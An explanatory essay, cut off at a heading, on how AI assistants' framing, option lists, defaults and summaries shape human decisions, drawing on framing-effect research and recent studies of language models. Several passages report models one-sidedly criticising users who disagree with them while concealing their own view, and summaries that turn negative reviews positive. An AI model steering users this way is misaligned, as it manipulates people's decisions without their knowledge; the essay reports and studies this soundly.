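# How AI assistants' framing of questions shapes human judgement, and what it means to delegate judgement to a tool

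## How a tool can influence a decision before it answers

An AI assistant is a program that responds to a user's words by answering, asking questions, summarising, suggesting or acting. It is built on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. People use assistants to look things up, to get work done, and to help with decisions about their own lives. An assistant can influence such a decision through its advice, but also earlier, through the way it sets out the problem. Psychologists were studying this second kind of influence with paper questionnaires decades before AI assistants existed.

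People often ask AI assistants what they should do. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic classified some 639,000 conversations with its assistant Claude. In about 38,000 of them, roughly 6%, people wanted to know what they themselves should do. Of those, 26% concerned jobs and careers.

Suppose, then, that a woman has a job offer in another city. She types that she has the offer and asks whether she should take it. The assistant replies with a table:

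| | Current city | New city |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay after tax | £2,600 | £3,300 |
| Monthly rent, similar flat | £800 | £1,200 |
| Left after rent | £1,800 | £2,100 |

Every figure in the table is right, but there is no row for her father, who lives ten minutes from her current flat, or for the work, which she expects to find duller. She hadn't mentioned either, and the assistant didn't ask. She wanted to know whether to take the job, but the assistant instead worked out which city would leave her more money after rent.

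Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant whether to take a job, and the reply correctly subtracts her rent from the pay. The subtraction follows a rule, but deciding whether to take the job requires judgement, which means working out what matters in a case and what to believe or do about it when no rule settles the answer. The reply also includes a view of what matters, and she may not notice that she has been given one.

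### Five points of influence

An assistant can affect a user's decision through the question it asks, the options it lists, how it describes them, which one it preselects, and the answer it gives.

A frame is a way of posing a problem. It includes the question asked, the considerations made prominent and the words used for the options. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, used "decision frame" to mean the chooser's conception of the possible acts, their outcomes and the odds that connect the two. On their account, this conception depends partly on how the problem is worded and partly on the chooser's own norms and habits. So a table comparing a woman's options does not fix how she sees her choice. If the table leaves out her father but he is already on her mind, she will add the missing row herself. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote with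 news reports in mind and paid more attention to the text. Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, and held that what a text omits can guide its readers as much as what it includes.

The table also has two columns, so it presents two options. Her option set, the range of alternatives she sees or considers, could be larger. She could ask the new employer whether she can work from where she lives now, or take the offer to her present boss and ask for a raise. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, studied how six language models put together lists of options for shoppers. A shop picks from its stock, whereas a model writes a new list each time, and the same request can produce different brands. With web search switched off, the models left out many established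 brands, but some of these appeared when the researchers added distinctive cues about them to the request. The job case looks similar in one respect: the assistant could probably discuss remote work well if she raised it, but she has to think of it first.

A tool can also influence a decision by how it describes the options. The new job leaves her £300 a month better off, or £3,600 a year, or about £10 a day. Her rent would go up by £400, or by half. These descriptions are all true, but they can give different impressions. A framing effect occurs when a change of frame changes people's decisions. In the best-known case, Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, people's preferences reversed when the same outcomes were described as deaths instead of lives saved.

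People tend to give a quality more weight when it is expressed as a number, which matters for a table like hers. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments in which people had to trade one quality against another. In one, 2,000 participants chose which of two engineers to promote, one likelier to advance and the other likelier to stay with the firm. When only the prospects of advancement were given as a percentage, 44.2% chose the engineer likelier to advance; when only retention was, 21.8% did. The share was 27.9% when both were percentages and 32.7% when both were in words, a difference that chance could explain. Participants had a key that translated the words into numbers, so they lacked no information. If the assistant had written "you would see your father less often" underneath the table, she might still have given that remark less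 weight than the figures.

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. If the woman stays silent, her offer lapses by default and she stays where she is. An assistant with access to her email could reverse this by telling her that it will send an acceptance on Friday unless she stops it. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) points out that defaults are hard to avoid, because something has to happen when the chooser does nothing. The main exception is to make people choose before they can go on. Choice architecture is the wider term for the arrangement of options, wording, order and defaults within which a person chooses. Whoever organises it is a choice architect, and Thaler and Sunstein think that most choice architects, such as doctors setting out treatments or parents explaining schools, don't realise they are.

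The answer, to take the job or turn it down, comes last. She can recognise this as advice and argue with it. The other four are harder to argue with because they may contain nothing false. A question is neither true nor false, and a list of two options need not include any claim that there are only two. "£300 a month" and "£10 a day" are both accurate, or nearly so. A default makes no factual claim. A fact-checker could approve the whole reply, and the woman could still accept an offer that she would have declined if the reply had begun by asking whom she would be leaving behind. The table may have helped her, because money may well be the right thing to ask about if she is behind on her debts. But checking that the figures are accurate can't show whether it is.

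Much research on AI advice has looked only at the answer. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual model, in which a system recommends something and the user either accepts it or goes with their own view. The researchers asked 25 physicians to think aloud while treating difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with several kinds of AI information on screen. These included a recommended plan, but also notes that only described what was unusual about the patient or what other doctors had done. Different pieces of information affected the physicians' reasoning in different ways, such as by leading them to consider an alternative or resolve a contradiction. Counting only accepted and rejected recommendations would miss much of this.

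### Why every reply has a frame

Sticking to the facts doesn't keep an assistant from influencing a decision, because a reply of any length has to put something first and leave something out. Even a question back to the user picks a topic. Entman made the same point about journalists, who can follow every rule of objective reporting and still leave most readers with one dominant view of the matter.

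The frame can also come from the user. If the woman had written that she could hardly afford to say no, she would have been partly responsible for the focus on money. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions from fields such as law, medicine and finance, and found that models with good accuracy on each wording of a question did not always give stable answers when the wording changed and the facts stayed the same.

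Some of the frame does come from the model, though. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 questions with no correct answer to six current models. They first made each model pick a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they posed as a user who leaned one way or the other on the same questions and wanted help thinking them through. When the user leaned against the side the model had picked, 46% of the replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way as the model. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% gave no sign that the model had a view of its own. The frame a person gets also depends partly on which assistant they use. On public policy, two of the six models reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies, while each of the other four did so in no more than a quarter.

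Pradhan and colleagues studied the replies but did not measure what anyone decided after reading them, and a slanted text does not always influence its readers.

### Measuring influence

If the woman takes the job, we can't tell from her case alone whether the table influenced her, because nobody can see what she would have done with a different reply. Thousands of similar cases don't help much either, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot tell from its transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Comparing people who consulted an assistant with people who didn't can also mislead, because those who ask may be more torn to begin with, or may already have half decided to go.

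Randomly assigning people to different presentations avoids this problem. In another experiment, Chang and colleagues asked 1,000 people to choose between a five-star hotel at $400 a night and a three-star hotel at $100. A random half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of star icons. The other half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. Because the groups were random, they should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, such as a taste for luxury. Any difference in their choices too large for chance to explain must therefore come from the presentation. People chose the more expensive hotel 33.0% of the time when the prices were shown as numbers and 51.6% of the time when the ratings were shown as numbers.

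Subtracting one share from the other gives a difference of 18.6 percentage points, so in a group of 100 people, about 19 more would choose the more expensive hotel. Relative to the starting share of 33.0%, the rise is about 56%. Both figures are correct, but the second is about three times as large, so it helps to check which one a study reports.

The hotels were imaginary, and people may take more care when something is at stake. Chang and colleagues tested this by asking participants to choose another online worker, whose score in a trivia game would determine the participant's bonus. Participants saw each candidate's scores in a maths game and a game about angles. They chose the candidate who was better at maths 66.5% of the time when the maths scores were shown as numbers, and 54.5% of the time when the angles scores were shown as numbers. Maths scores happened to be the better predictor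 of trivia scores, and participants who saw the angles scores as numbers earned 6% less.

Percentage points suit a choice between options. Many experiments instead ask for a rating, and there researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in units of standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average). Say that two groups rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to take the job. Those who see the salary table average 58, those whose reply opens with a question about family average 50, and the standard deviation in each group is 20. Then

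d = (58 − 50) / 20 = 0.4

If the spreads differ, researchers pool them, giving more weight to the larger group. *Not normal* (2026), a simulation study of such measures, converts d into something easier to picture, the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. For bell-shaped ratings with equal spread, a d of 0.4 corresponds to a chance of about 61%, where 50% would mean no difference.

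Whether an effect of 0.4 is large depends on the benchmark. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and many papers still do. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these values arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with others in the same literature. In social psychology, according to figures collected in *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* (2026), 0.15 is small, 0.36 is medium and 0.65 is large, so 0.4 would be slightly above medium. A small effect can still be important, as in Lakens's example of a programme that reliably reduces suicides with a d of only 0.1. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025) points out that a small effect that occurs often can add up to more than a large one that occurs rarely. A slight tilt towards money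 might hardly matter in one conversation about one job, but it could matter more if the same assistant gives it to everyone who asks.

We can use these measures to ask how much the framing of a problem changes what people decide, but no effect size can show what a person delegates to a tool when it frames the problem.

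## Framing effects: the same facts in different words

In their 1981 disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease, which experts expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programmes for fighting it, treating the forecasts of each programme's results as exact. One group of 152 read the results in terms of people saved, and another group of 155 read them in terms of people dying.

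| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22% chose this) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die (78%) |

Both versions offer the same two programmes. If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. But the share of students choosing the sure programme was 50 percentage points lower when the outcomes were described as deaths. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half the students would have answered differently had they seen the other version. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

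Either choice can be defended. On average 200 people survive under both programmes, but there are reasons to consider more than the average. Someone might choose the certain option to avoid the risk of losing everyone, or the gamble to avoid giving up on 400 people who still have a chance. It is harder to defend switching between the two merely because the wording has changed from "saved" to "die".

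Framing effects violate the principle of invariance, which Tversky and Kahneman define in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* as the requirement that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". Two descriptions represent the same problem if the chooser would agree, on reflection, that they do. Theorists have criticised other principles of rational choice, and some have even dropped transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. But invariance seemed so obvious that most theorists assumed it without stating it.

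Invariance requires a person to give up one of two conflicting answers, but it doesn't specify which. Tversky and Kahneman sometimes gave people both versions of the disease problem and discussed the conflict with them. Although they wanted to be consistent, many people still preferred the sure programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman compared this to a visual illusion in which one of two equal lines still looks longer after you have measured both.

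### Prospect theory and the reversal

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their model of risky choice, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. "Saved" suggests a reference point at which all 600 are dead, so survivors are gains, while "die" suggests one at which everyone is alive, so deaths are losses. People become less sensitive to further gains or losses as the total grows, so going from 0 to 200 feels like a bigger change than going from 400 to 600.

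Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on this. They had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between money gambles and sure amounts, and fitted a value function v to the choices. With the median estimates, it is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

The estimates come from money, so applying them to lives only illustrates the mechanism. For lives saved, the comparison is

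sure programme: 200^0.88 ≈ 106

gamble: 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93

The sure programme is worth more. For deaths, leaving out the multiplier of 2.25 for the moment, it is

sure programme: 400^0.88 ≈ 195

gamble: 2/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 186

These are amounts of harm, so the smaller number is better and the gamble wins. With an exponent of 1 instead of 0.88, the two programmes would tie in both versions.

The multiplier stands for loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Here it multiplies both harms by 2.25, so it can't change which is larger. The reversal comes from the curve, though people often attribute it to loss aversion. The full model also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which are lower than most moderate and high probabilities. By the 1992 formula, the one-third chance of saving everyone barely changes, but the two-thirds chance of 600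 deaths counts as only about 0.56. That lowers the harm of the gamble from 186 to about 157, which makes the gamble even more attractive.

The calculation gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, points out that prospect theory has no account of error. Taken literally, the theory implies that everybody picks the sure programme in one version and the gamble in the other, but about a quarter of the original students did not.

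Another difficulty concerns the gamble's zero outcomes, such as a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. These add nothing in the formula, so deleting them should make no difference. But *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports that the framing effect usually disappears when researchers delete the zero outcomes, and grows when they delete the other outcomes and keep the zeros. Fuzzy-trace theory, a rival account, explains this better. It holds that people reduce the options to a rough gist, so they prefer "some people are saved" to "some are saved or none are", and "some die or none do" to "some die". Without the zero outcomes, the gists of the two options barely differ.

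### Equivalent words and different emphasis

The disease problem is a case of equivalence framing, which describes the same facts in logically equivalent words. A medical example comes from a 1982 study of lung cancer treatments by McNeil, Tversky and colleagues. Some people read that of 100 patients who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. With radiation, all 100 live through the treatment, 77 are alive after a year and 22 after five. Others read the same results as deaths, for example that 10 of 100 patients die during or soon after surgery and none during radiation. Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% preferred radiation when they read about survival and 44% when they read about deaths. Experienced physicians were as susceptible as patients. This example is less secure than the disease problem. Macchi and Zulato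 (2021) note in *Numbers do not add up!* that studies modelled on it have produced conflicting evidence and that researchers have questioned its method.

Emphasis framing makes some true considerations prominent and leaves others out. Kühberger borrows an example from the political scientist James Druckman, in which a speaker can present government assistance to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a matter of public spending. Suppose a voter supports the assistance after hearing about hardship and opposes it after hearing about the budget. She hasn't contradicted herself, because neither description follows from the other, whereas with the cancer figures, subtracting from 100 turns one description into the other. She may have learned something new from the speech about the budget, or been reminded of something she cares about. Her change of mind doesn't prove that she is making a mistake,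 though she may be making one if she considers only what the last speaker mentioned.

In the job case from the previous section, "£300 a month" and "£3,600 a year" are equivalent frames. The table that leaves out the woman's father is an emphasis frame, and she could reasonably reach a different decision once somebody mentions him.

Some philosophers would excuse more than this. Kühberger cites José Luis Bermúdez, who uses the Greek story of Agamemnon and his daughter Iphigenia. Agamemnon can see killing her as obeying a goddess or as murdering his child. Bermúdez thinks it can be rational to value the act differently under the two descriptions, even for someone who knows they refer to the same act. This is plausible when each description gives its own reason for or against acting. As Kühberger says, it is harder to believe when the same project is described as having either a 70% chance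 of success or a 30% chance of failure.

### How well the effect has held up

Researchers have repeated the disease problem many times, and the effect has held up better than many classic findings in psychology, though it is usually smaller than in 1981. Kühberger describes a 1999 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, that covered more than 40 studies of similar problems. On average, 63% of people chose the sure option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss, a gap of 22 percentage points compared with 50 in the original study.

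Pooled results can mislead if journals publish only the studies that found an effect. A 2018 meta-analysis of risky-choice framing corrected for this and found a d of 0.52. The Many Labs project, which counted every participating laboratory's results whether or not they showed an effect, found 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries during the Covid-19 pandemic found a similar figure on a related measure for proportions, 0.61, which is roughly the difference between 65% and 35%. By the benchmarks for social psychology in the previous section, an effect of 0.6 is nearly large.

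The effect also doesn't depend on the number 600 or on disease. For *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies*, DeKay and colleagues ran many tiny experiments that varied the problem in several ways at once. They asked about human lives, animals, crops and money, changed the amounts, and used 13 probabilities. The gap averaged about 26 points and appeared under almost all variations.

The evidence for other kinds of equivalence framing is weaker. In goal framing, a message describes either what people gain by doing something, such as going to a cancer screening, or what they lose by not doing it. Kühberger reports effects of about 0.10 on how persuasive people find such messages, and judges the evidence weak at best. In attribute framing, the wording describes a single quality, as when a shop labels beef "75% lean" or "25% fat". A meta-analysis of food studies found a large effect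 on attitudes (0.82) but almost none on what people intended to do (0.05). So an experiment that measures only how good an option sounds can overstate how much the wording would change behaviour.

Being good with numbers gives little protection against framing effects, and researchers have found no consistent link between these effects and a person's style of thinking. Making people deliberate does seem to shrink the effects. Tversky and Kahneman reported that framing effects on choices about money persist when the money is real. Nobody has tested the disease problem with real lives, so we have to infer how people would choose from hypothetical epidemics and small gambles.

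Describing the options in full may do the most to reduce framing effects. In the disease problem, descriptions of the sure programme mention only the 200 people who live or only the 400 who die. When Druckman wrote that 200 people would be saved and 400 would die, the framing effect disappeared, and several other researchers found the same. This result also suggests that the two original versions may not have meant the same thing to the people who read them.

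### "At least 200"

The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the reversal comes largely from ordinary habits of reading. His argument can be set out in steps:

1. A plain number often means "at least" that number. Someone who tells you that she has £20 hasn't denied having £25.
2. A reader may therefore take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will live, with some hope for the other 400.
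3. In the same way, "400 people will die" may mean 400 deaths or more.
4. The gambles account for all 600 people, so they leave no such room.
5. The sure programme then really is better than the gamble in one version and worse in the other, and a sensible reader would switch.

The reasoning is valid if people read the numbers this way, and some do. Mandel asked people how they understood the options, and DeKay reports that "at least" readings were most common for the incomplete descriptions of the sure programme. The remaining question is how much of the reversal these readings explain.

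Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose to save 200 people for sure and 26% chose to let 400 die for sure. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. But with only about 38 people in each condition, a drop of that size could easily be due to chance. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each condition and still found a strong framing effect with the precise wording. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years, and among his last 250 students, 63% chose to save 200 for sure and 25% chose to let 400 die. Mandel disputed parts of the replication in a published reply, but an effect this large in two bigger samples is hard to explain by people reading "200" as "at least 200".

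A money problem from Tversky and Kahneman supports the same conclusion. They told some people to imagine being $300 richer and to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Others imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Both groups were choosing between ending up $400 richer for certain and an even chance of ending up $500 or $300 richer. In the gain version, 72% took the certain amount, compared with 36% in the loss version. The sure option here doesn't leave any group of people unmentioned, so participants had much less room to read it hopefully or gloomily.

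DeKay has tried the most direct test, which is to describe both options completely. With Shiyu Dou, he tested every combination of complete and partial descriptions and was surprised to find some framing effect even when nothing was missing. That comparison involved only 97 people, and the sure option always came first, so DeKay repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults. He assigned far more of them to the conditions with complete descriptions and varied the order of the options, and the effect persisted. In DeKay (2024), the frame still predicted people's choices in a replication sample after each of five statistical models accounted for differences in what the descriptions mentioned.

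Mandel seems to be right that incomplete descriptions contribute to the framing effect, but some of the effect remains when the descriptions are complete.

### What a choice of words gives away

A broader objection applies even when every number is exact. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that psychologists have used too thin a notion of equivalence. With the beef label as an example, the argument goes like this:

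1. Speakers don't choose at random between equivalent descriptions. They are more likely to call beef "75% lean" if they think that beef is usually fattier than that.
2. A listener can therefore infer from the wording something about what the speaker expects or thinks.
3. What the listener infers can matter for the choice, since being leaner than usual is a reason to buy.
4. So two descriptions can follow logically from each other and still give a listener different information.
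5. Invariance rules out different choices only when the information is the same, so a listener who responds to the wording need not be inconsistent.

Sher and McKenzie call two frames "information equivalent" when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice of frame. They argue that a framing effect shows irrationality only when the frames meet this condition, though psychologists have usually interpreted framing effects as irrational.

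There is good evidence that people make such inferences. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 597 people a short report on a study that had found no difference between girls and boys at maths. Half read that girls do as well as boys, and half that boys do as well as girls. The group named last serves as the standard of comparison, which hints that it is the better one. People were more likely to choose boys as naturally more skilled when boys were the standard. The researchers also used two invented peoples to test how well each person could work out a speaker's beliefs from this kind of sentence. Those who did better on this test were more likely to follow the hint about boys and girls, which is the opposite of what we would expect if framing effects came only from careless reading.

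People can also notice a hint and reject it. About 70% of the participants identified the comparison sentences as an influence on their judgement, and among them the wording changed the share choosing boys by 22 points, compared with 42 points among the rest. In a further experiment about groups with no reputation for maths, recognising the influence did not reduce the effect, presumably because there was no stereotype to resist.

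The experiment supports the first steps of the argument for one kind of sentence. It is less clear how far leakage explains the disease problem. A participant might reasonably suppose that whoever wrote "200 people will be saved" favours that programme, since participants don't know that the researchers assigned the versions at random. But this can't fully explain the effect, because some people still felt drawn to both wordings when Tversky and Kahneman showed them the two together. At that point they could no longer infer the speaker's opinion from the choice of words, and they regarded their own answers as inconsistent.

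Some framing effects are also plain mistakes, whatever a listener infers. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices at once. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most popular combination, which 73% chose, was the sure gain with the risky loss. Only 3% chose the reverse. Adding up the outcomes gives

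popular pair: 25% chance of winning $240, 75% chance of losing $760

unpopular pair: 25% chance of winning $250, 75% chance of losing $750

The unpopular pair is $10 better whether one wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the totals to another 86 people, all of them chose the better pair. In a version with smaller sums and a chance of playing for real, 60% still picked the worse one. The change here was in how the problem was divided up, and no hint about the speaker's views could make it sensible to give up $10 in every case.

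Kühberger concludes from the literature as a whole that framing effects reflect adaptive ways of thinking more than irrationality. That seems fair for the beef label and perhaps for part of the disease problem, but it describes the two money choices poorly.

### When the speaker knows more than the listener

Sher and McKenzie's argument matters most when the listener thinks that the speaker is well informed. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that 90 of 100 people survive an operation. The patient may take this as encouragement, and may be right to. Say that surgeons who favour an operation talk about survival 80% of the time, that surgeons who have doubts do so 40% of the time, and that the patient starts out thinking either attitude equally likely. After hearing about survival, the chance that this surgeon favours the operation is

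(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 67%

If both kinds of surgeon talked about survival equally often, the figure would stay at 50% and the wording would be useless as a hint. The same would be true if every surgeon in the hospital read from the same leaflet. If the surgeon then recommends the operation outright, the patient should not count the encouraging words as a further reason, since they were only evidence of that same opinion.

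A speaker's choice of words may also reflect what the speaker wants. When shops proposed charging more for credit card purchases, card industry representatives asked them to call the difference a discount for cash rather than a surcharge for cards. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by loss aversion, since customers mind a surcharge more than missing a discount. On Sher and McKenzie's view, customers also infer from the label which price is normal. But the industry chose the label to encourage card use, and a customer who took it as neutral information would be misled about that motive.

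If a user treats an AI assistant as a knowledgeable adviser, and it tells her that an operation has a 90% survival rate, she may take the wording as a sign that it recommends the operation. That inference is sound only if the assistant would have worded things differently had the evidence been worse. The wording might instead echo her question or reflect an incidental detail of how the information was presented to the assistant, in which case she would be responding sensibly to a hint it had not given. Language models are sensitive to such details, and *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that three older models often changed their choices when the order of the options changed. The user can ask for the number of deaths as well as survivors, and ask separately whether the assistant recommends the operation and why. The full figures may not remove the effect of the wording, but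 she can check the reasons given for a recommendation.

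## When an assistant rewords or summarises

In experiments such as the disease problem, researchers write both versions of a problem and can check that they are equivalent. A user who asks an AI assistant to summarise a document often reads only the summary. Summaries are rarely equivalent to the original because they have to leave something out, so most are emphasis frames.

Suppose the woman with the job offer pastes in her four-page offer letter and asks for the main points. A clause on the third page requires her to repay her moving allowance if she leaves within two years. The assistant could soften the clause by writing that the company "covers your moving costs, with a two-year commitment". It could leave the clause out. Or it could give most of its space to the salary and holidays on the first page and mention the clause only in the last line. In each case she could think the offer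 is better than it is without having read anything false.

### How often the tone changes

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, tried to count such changes of tone. The researchers, from the University of California San Diego, had four language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled every original and every summary as positive, negative or neutral. The measure of framing change is a simple share:

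framing change = summaries whose label differs from the original's / all summaries

Averaged over both kinds of text, the four models changed the label 21.86% of the time. On the reviews, three of them changed it between 14.5% and 16% of the time, and Phi-3-mini changed it 34.5% of the time. On the interviews, all four changed it between about 22% and 26% of the time. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, two versions of Llama 3, and Phi-3-mini, which were already old in 2025 and mostly small.

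Summaries rarely reversed the tone of the original. Fewer than 1% of interview summaries and at most 4% of review summaries changed it from positive to negative or the other way. The models flattened the tone more often than they heightened it, and with reviews the most common change was from positive to neutral.

A change of label isn't always a fault. One customer called a Samsung tablet fun, light and fast, but complained about its storage, connection and battery, and returned it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary kept some of the praise and most of the complaints, but dropped the remark that the customer still enjoyed the tablet most of the time. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, which counts as a framing change. But a customer who returns a tablet is hardly neutral about it, so the summary may have conveyed the verdict better than the review's label did.

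The labelling is also noisy. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's label matched the customer's star rating 92% of the time. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary of that review were unrelated, the two labels would disagree in about 15% of cases (1 − 0.92²) even if the summaries changed nothing. Three of the four models had roughly that rate on reviews. The mistakes probably are related, since an ambiguous review tends to produce an ambiguous summary, so the share of false alarms should be below 15%. Still, the 21.86% is a rough figure, more likely too high than too low.

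### From a changed tone to a changed purchase

The published version of the study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), gives a higher average of 26.42% across six models. The average rose because the researchers added a Gemma model and a Qwen model to the original four after a peer reviewer asked why the study left them out. Gemma-3-27B changed the label of 26.5% of reviews and 41.9% of interviews, and Qwen3-4B changed 27.8% and 45.9%. Both are newer than the original four and had higher rates on interviews than any of them, so we can't assume that the problem fades as models improve.

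Another reviewer objected that nobody had tested whether these changes affect what people do. Alessa and colleagues responded with an experiment in which some participants read neutral or negative product reviews, and others read model-written summaries that wrongly presented those reviews as positive. About 52% chose to buy after reading the original reviews, compared with about 84% after reading the summaries. Those who read the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

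This becomes "32% more likely to purchase" in the abstract of the published version. The 32 is the difference in percentage points between 84% and 52%, but most readers would take it as a relative increase. The relative increase is 84/52 − 1, or about 62%.

Either way the effect is large, but it applies only to summaries that had turned positive. Among the four original models, about 4% of review summaries did. If each of these raised the chance of a purchase by 32 points, the average over all summarised reviews would be

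0.04 × 32 ≈ 1.3 percentage points

and the lost sales from summaries that flattened a customer's praise would pull it down further. The experiment also says less about framing than it seems to. Someone who reads a positive summary of a negative review has been misinformed about what the reviewer thought, and it is sensible to buy on the strength of a good review. To learn how much tone alone matters, one would want a third group who read summaries that kept the reviewer's verdict but put it more warmly or coldly.

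### The weight of what comes first

Alessa and colleagues also checked whether models' summaries favour the start of a text. They split each original into thirds and used a separate program to score how close in meaning each third was to the summary. If the first third scored more than 0.05 higher than the middle third, they counted the summary as biased towards the beginning. This happened in 5.94% of cases with the original four models, and in 10.12% once Gemma and Qwen were included.

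The researchers concede that 0.05 is only a rule of thumb. It can also be reasonable for a summary to resemble the opening of a text, where writers often explain what the text is about. The researchers told their reviewers that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The senior reviewer was unconvinced and pointed out that summarising would then be pointless.

Asking a model to be even-handed may not help. When the researchers told one of the Llama models to be an unbiased summariser, to cover every part of the text and to preserve its sentiment, the share of review summaries that favoured the beginning of the review rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. The share that changed the review's tone barely rose, from 14.5% to 15.2%.

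Readers also give weight to what comes first, which matters because many websites place an AI summary above the material it summarises. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to imagine buying products such as a camera or a dog leash for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading the seller's description, again after an AI summary of customer reviews, and again after four actual reviews. A random half saw the reviews before the summary. The researchers rewrote real Amazon summaries to create a favourable and an unfavourable version of each, so an "easy to use" camera became difficult to use in the unfavourable version.

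From the statistical model that Wang and colleagues fitted, we can work out how far a summary moved a typical participant's attitude on a five-point scale:

| | Summary read before the reviews | Summary read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable summary | 1.5 points down | 0.6 points down |
| Favourable summary | 0.3 points up | 0.2 points up |

Participants had already read the seller's description, which presumably left them less room to move up than down. The reviews, by contrast, had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. When the reviews and the summary disagreed, the reviews moved people about twice as far. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more.

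These summaries differed in both their tone and their claims about the product, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of tone. But it does suggest that a misleading summary does less damage when people read the reviews afterwards, and even less when they have read the reviews first.

### Slanted history without false facts

A writer can get every historical fact right and still leave readers with a particular view of events. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, using a sample of 1,912 people with a similar make-up to the US population. Participants read short accounts of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968 that demanded better academic representation for ethnic minorities. They then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate.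 The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

One group read the Wikipedia entries. Another read accounts that the model GPT-4o had written in response to a plain request. Shu and colleagues call any slant in these accounts latent bias, meaning that it comes from the model without anyone asking for it. Two more groups read accounts that GPT-4o had written when instructed to take a liberal or a conservative slant, which the researchers call prompting bias. All the AI accounts were factually accurate but differed in framing, tone and emphasis.

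The unprompted slant had a small effect. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports an average score of 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after the plain GPT-4o accounts. The difference of 0.10 is 2.5% of the scale's range. Karell, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the effects were modest and probably appeared only because few people know much about these two events. He would have expected no effect for the attacks of 11 September 2001, about which many people hold firm views. The effects might add up over many conversations, but the experiment didn't test this.

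The slant that the researchers requested had a less even effect. Accounts with a liberal slant made the answers of liberals, moderates and conservatives somewhat more liberal, while accounts with a conservative slant mainly moved people who already leaned conservative. A reader knows about a slant she asked for, but not about one requested in an instruction that someone else wrote and she can't see. If she asks a plain question, she has no particular reason to suspect a slant.

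GPT-4o's accounts and Wikipedia's left people with slightly different opinions, but the comparison doesn't show which set was slanted. If Wikipedia's entries lean a little conservative on these events, GPT-4o's could be fairer.

### What a bad presentation costs

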